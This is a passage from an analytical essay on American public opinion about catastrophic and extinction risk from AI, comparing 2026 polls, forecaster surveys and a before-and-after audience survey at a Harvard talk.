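### Three ways to estimate an informed view

The quickest way to check whether the public's views are informed is to compare them with experts' views, which works well when experts agree. Someone who doubts human-caused warming disagrees with about 97 percent of climate scientists and has probably missed something. On catastrophic AI risk, experts' estimates range from LeCun's zero to above Irving's 50 percent, so nearly any answer to a poll will match some well-credentialed expert's opinion. The 5 percent median from 2023 doesn't solve this, because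 a different choice of experts would have produced a different median. Experts also have their own values, so a voter who knew the same facts could reasonably choose differently.

Researchers can also model what people would think if they knew more. Bartels did this for presidential elections by comparing voters who were similar in everything but knowledge. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36 percent were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. At face value, this suggests that a better-informed public would worry more.

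But the gap might have nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose 60 percent of younger adults and 30 percent of older ones are worried, however much they know. Suppose also that younger adults make up 80 percent of the people who know a lot about AI and 40 percent of everyone else. Then:

worried, among people who know a lot = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

worried, among everyone else = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

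A model that takes age into account would remove this false effect of knowledge. But it couldn't remove the effect of something nobody measured, such as a fear of AI that led some people to read about it. The people in the 2024 survey also rated their own knowledge, and some probably overestimated it.

The third way is to let a random sample of the public learn about the issue. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey the sample, give everyone balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question opposing experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and ends with joint recommendations. Participants keep their own values, so this method comes closest to an informed benchmark. It also handles expert disagreement better, because the organisers don't have to decide who is right. However, they still choose which experts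 to invite, and a biased briefing could push everyone the same way.

### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially" sets a low bar, since someone who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction could truthfully say she is very concerned.

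A *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September asked about the size of the risk instead. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Another 22 percent thought there was little or no risk, as Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported. (The pollster, Public First of London, is a different organisation from the American campaign network with the same name.)

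CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when a Quinnipiac University poll made people choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so autonomously. Many people who fear for human survival may therefore be picturing a terrorist or hostile government using AI, rather than AI escaping human control.

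CBS summed up opinion on the pace of development as wanting to slow it but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results are similar. Given four options, 47 percent chose slowing down, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. The *Politico* poll's results seem different, with 48 percent saying AI was already "good enough" and wanting a pause, and 31 percent wanting development to continue. But if that poll gave people no middle option, those who wanted to slow down had to choose another answer. If about four in ten of Quinnipiac's 47 percent had chosen a pause instead, its 30 percent would have risen to 48.

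Question wording matters less for safety rules because the majorities are so large. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. In the spring, 75 percent had told YouGov (2026) that AI should be more regulated, and 4 percent wanted less regulation. Experts lean the same way. In the survey of AI researchers reported on 7 November, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

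### Did that month's warnings change opinion?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. The three polls followed within about three weeks. To find out whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, we need polls that asked the same question before and after them, because different questions can give very different results.

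Two earlier polls produced very different results. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Eight months later, only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The gap is more likely to come from differences in the answer options and the kinds of people polled than from a halving of fear.

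Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans said it would, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53 percent, so the warnings had no visible effect on this answer. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing her mind about how AI will affect her daily life.

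YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned, falling to 43 percent that November and 36 percent at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) reported that concern then rose during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives had hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. The increase among liberals is large, but concern had started rising at least a year before Coxon resigned.

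A majority of Americans clearly preferred caution long before the warnings. In May 2025, 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). Sixteen months later, the two cautious options in Quinnipiac's poll also drew a combined 77 percent, though the exact match is a coincidence because the questions differed.

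Even a sharp rise in late September wouldn't prove that people had taken a cue from experts. News about rogue AI agents was spreading at the same time, and some voters could have been frightened by reading about a hacking incident instead. Worry about AI was also growing anyway. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73 percent the year before. If fear of extinction had been rising by one point a month, a September poll would show six points more than a March poll even if Coxon had no effect. The public could also have influenced executives, who might have called for a slowdown partly because people were already uneasy.

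Interviewing the same people before and after a warning would help. But people who hear about a resignation at an AI company probably differ from those who don't, so only a randomised experiment like the one outlined earlier could isolate the warning's effect.

The polls show that many people were open to persuasion. About half of the *Politico* respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls describe the same public, roughly a quarter of Americans believe these leaders' warnings are sincere without trusting the leaders. That is reasonable if they think the warnings go against the leaders' own interests.

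Party cues may also be starting to matter. In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans rated AI's risk to society almost equally. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by late September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk, so Republicans may have been following him. But conservatives' concern about extinction hadn't fallen since 2023, so if Trump influenced them, he did so by preventing a rise, which polls can't show. Liberals may equally have been reacting against him. The division is also only partial. In the *Politico* poll, 60 percent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's, and the people who were almost certain of it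 came equally from both groups.

### The public expects less harm than forecasters do

In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent.

This comparison is more useful than most because experts and superforecasters have often disagreed about AI, and here they nearly agree. Both groups also thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035, so halving their estimates gives about 31 and 35 percent by that year. The public's estimate for 2050 is therefore roughly the same as the forecasters' estimates for 2035.

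It seems odd that a public so worried about extinction expects less harm than the experts do. Extinction by 2050 would also count as a disaster that kills at least 50 people, so nobody should think it the more likely of the two. If the 53 percent who told YouGov in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity had all meant a better than even chance by 2050, more than half the public would also have to give the smaller disaster better than even odds. The typical forecast for that disaster then couldn't be as low as 35 percent.

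Most of them probably meant something looser. The question seems to have set no deadline, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may call a one in five chance "somewhat likely". Questions about concern are even harder to turn into probabilities, because concern can depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent may be very concerned about meningitis and still think her child will almost certainly never catch it.

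People may also forecast less harm because they don't expect AI to improve much. In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 adults how AI compared with professionals in various jobs, and how it would compare in ten years.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
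| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Except in medicine, people expected AI in 2036 to be hardly more capable than in 2026, which would be a remarkable slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March a slight majority had thought AI was developing faster than they expected, but that surprise doesn't seem to have changed what people expected next. Someone who expects AI to stay about as good as it is now has good reason to expect fewer disasters than a forecaster who thinks it may soon outperform the best human experts.

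These low expectations fit badly with a fear that AI will take over, but they fit well with a fear that people will misuse it, since a criminal doesn't need a superhuman system. They fit less well with the infrastructure errors and cyberattacks that forecasters mostly had in mind. Members of the public may not have thought of a failed power grid when they gave their estimates, because it is less memorable than a film about killer robots.

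Many people also seem to hold their views about AI and extinction lightly. In Jain's poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI. Some may have left it out because they believed no politician could do anything about it, but people who had thought hard about extinction would probably rank it above grocery prices. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), most Americans were concerned about AI's long-term effects, but only about half had thought about them with any frequency.

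The public is also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. In YouGov's spring survey, 46 percent expected negative effects on society, but only 28 percent expected negative effects on their own lives. People know their own lives firsthand and learn about society mostly from the news, so they may rely more on cues when judging AI's effects on society.

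If the public learned more, it would probably raise its forecast of ordinary disasters. Experts and superforecasters both think that forecast is too low, and it seems to rest partly on an expectation of very slow AI progress, which has led to poor forecasts so far. We have no similar evidence about which way an informed public would move on extinction. The public gives more alarming answers in polls than the typical researcher does, but researchers are divided, and many members of the public may not mean their answers as probabilities.

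### What happens when people learn more

A deliberative poll about catastrophic risk would be the obvious test, but organisers have tended to choose other AI questions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to write recommendations on European AI policy. Neither set out to measure how learning changes people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. An assembly's joint recommendations wouldn't show this anyway, because members can agree on a policy while their estimates of the risk move in opposite directions.

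The closest before-and-after evidence on opinions is the survey by Kestin and Soares of the audience at Soares's Harvard talk, described earlier. People answered both times on the same evening, so outside news can't explain the change, as it could with polls taken months apart. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

The audience was far from a random sample. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll and only about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The event was also less balanced than a deliberative poll, because nobody on stage was there to argue that the danger was small. Kestin had, however, collected objections beforehand, including the idea that language models might understand human values better because they learn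 from human writing.

The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates how much people's views changed. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and a few people changing their range were enough to move it. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Their answers also aren't directly comparable with the 5 percent median of AI researchers, because their question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and the researchers' question didn't.

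How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the danger.

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

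Before the talk, people who had read a lot and people who had read little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known least tended to give the highest estimates. If we treat the well-read members of the audience as a rough benchmark for informed views, the least informed members were close to that benchmark before the talk and further from it afterwards.

The well-read people did not start with higher estimates than the newcomers, which suggests that the newcomers were not just catching up on evidence the others had seen years ago. The well-read people may have come across good objections elsewhere, or the effect of a persuasive talk may wear off. A third survey a month later would have helped to show which. The benchmark is also poor, because the groups were small and people who had read a great deal and found the idea silly probably didn't attend.

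After the event, 29 estimates rose and 6 fell. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result was 3,734 times more probable if the event tended to raise people's estimates than if rises and falls were equally likely. They chose the size of that tendency to fit the results, which makes the ratio as high as it could be, but a split this uneven is still very unlikely to be luck. It is good evidence that the event persuaded people, though it can't show whether their estimates became more accurate.

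Opinion moved much less when both sides had capable advocates, as in the 2023 trial and the Toronto debate. So deliberation about catastrophe seems to leave most people close to their original views, though newcomers may move towards whoever is speaking.

We can't conclude that the views people form from cues are already close to informed ones. The two sides in the 2023 trial stayed far apart, and they can't both be right. Those participants had also studied the question and defended a position before the trial, but most of the public has done neither. A random sample would probably be easier to persuade, as the newcomers at Harvard were, but we can't predict which way its views would shift after hearing balanced speakers.

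A deliberative poll on AI risk should therefore ask about more than extinction. People who spent a weekend studying the evidence might well come to expect more capable AI and more cyberattacks, while still disagreeing as much as experts do about the chance of extinction. They could still reach a clear view on policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent of people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and most of them had probably never heard a serious argument against doing so. Legislators would learn a lot from a poll that showed how many people still wanted this after hearing such an argument.
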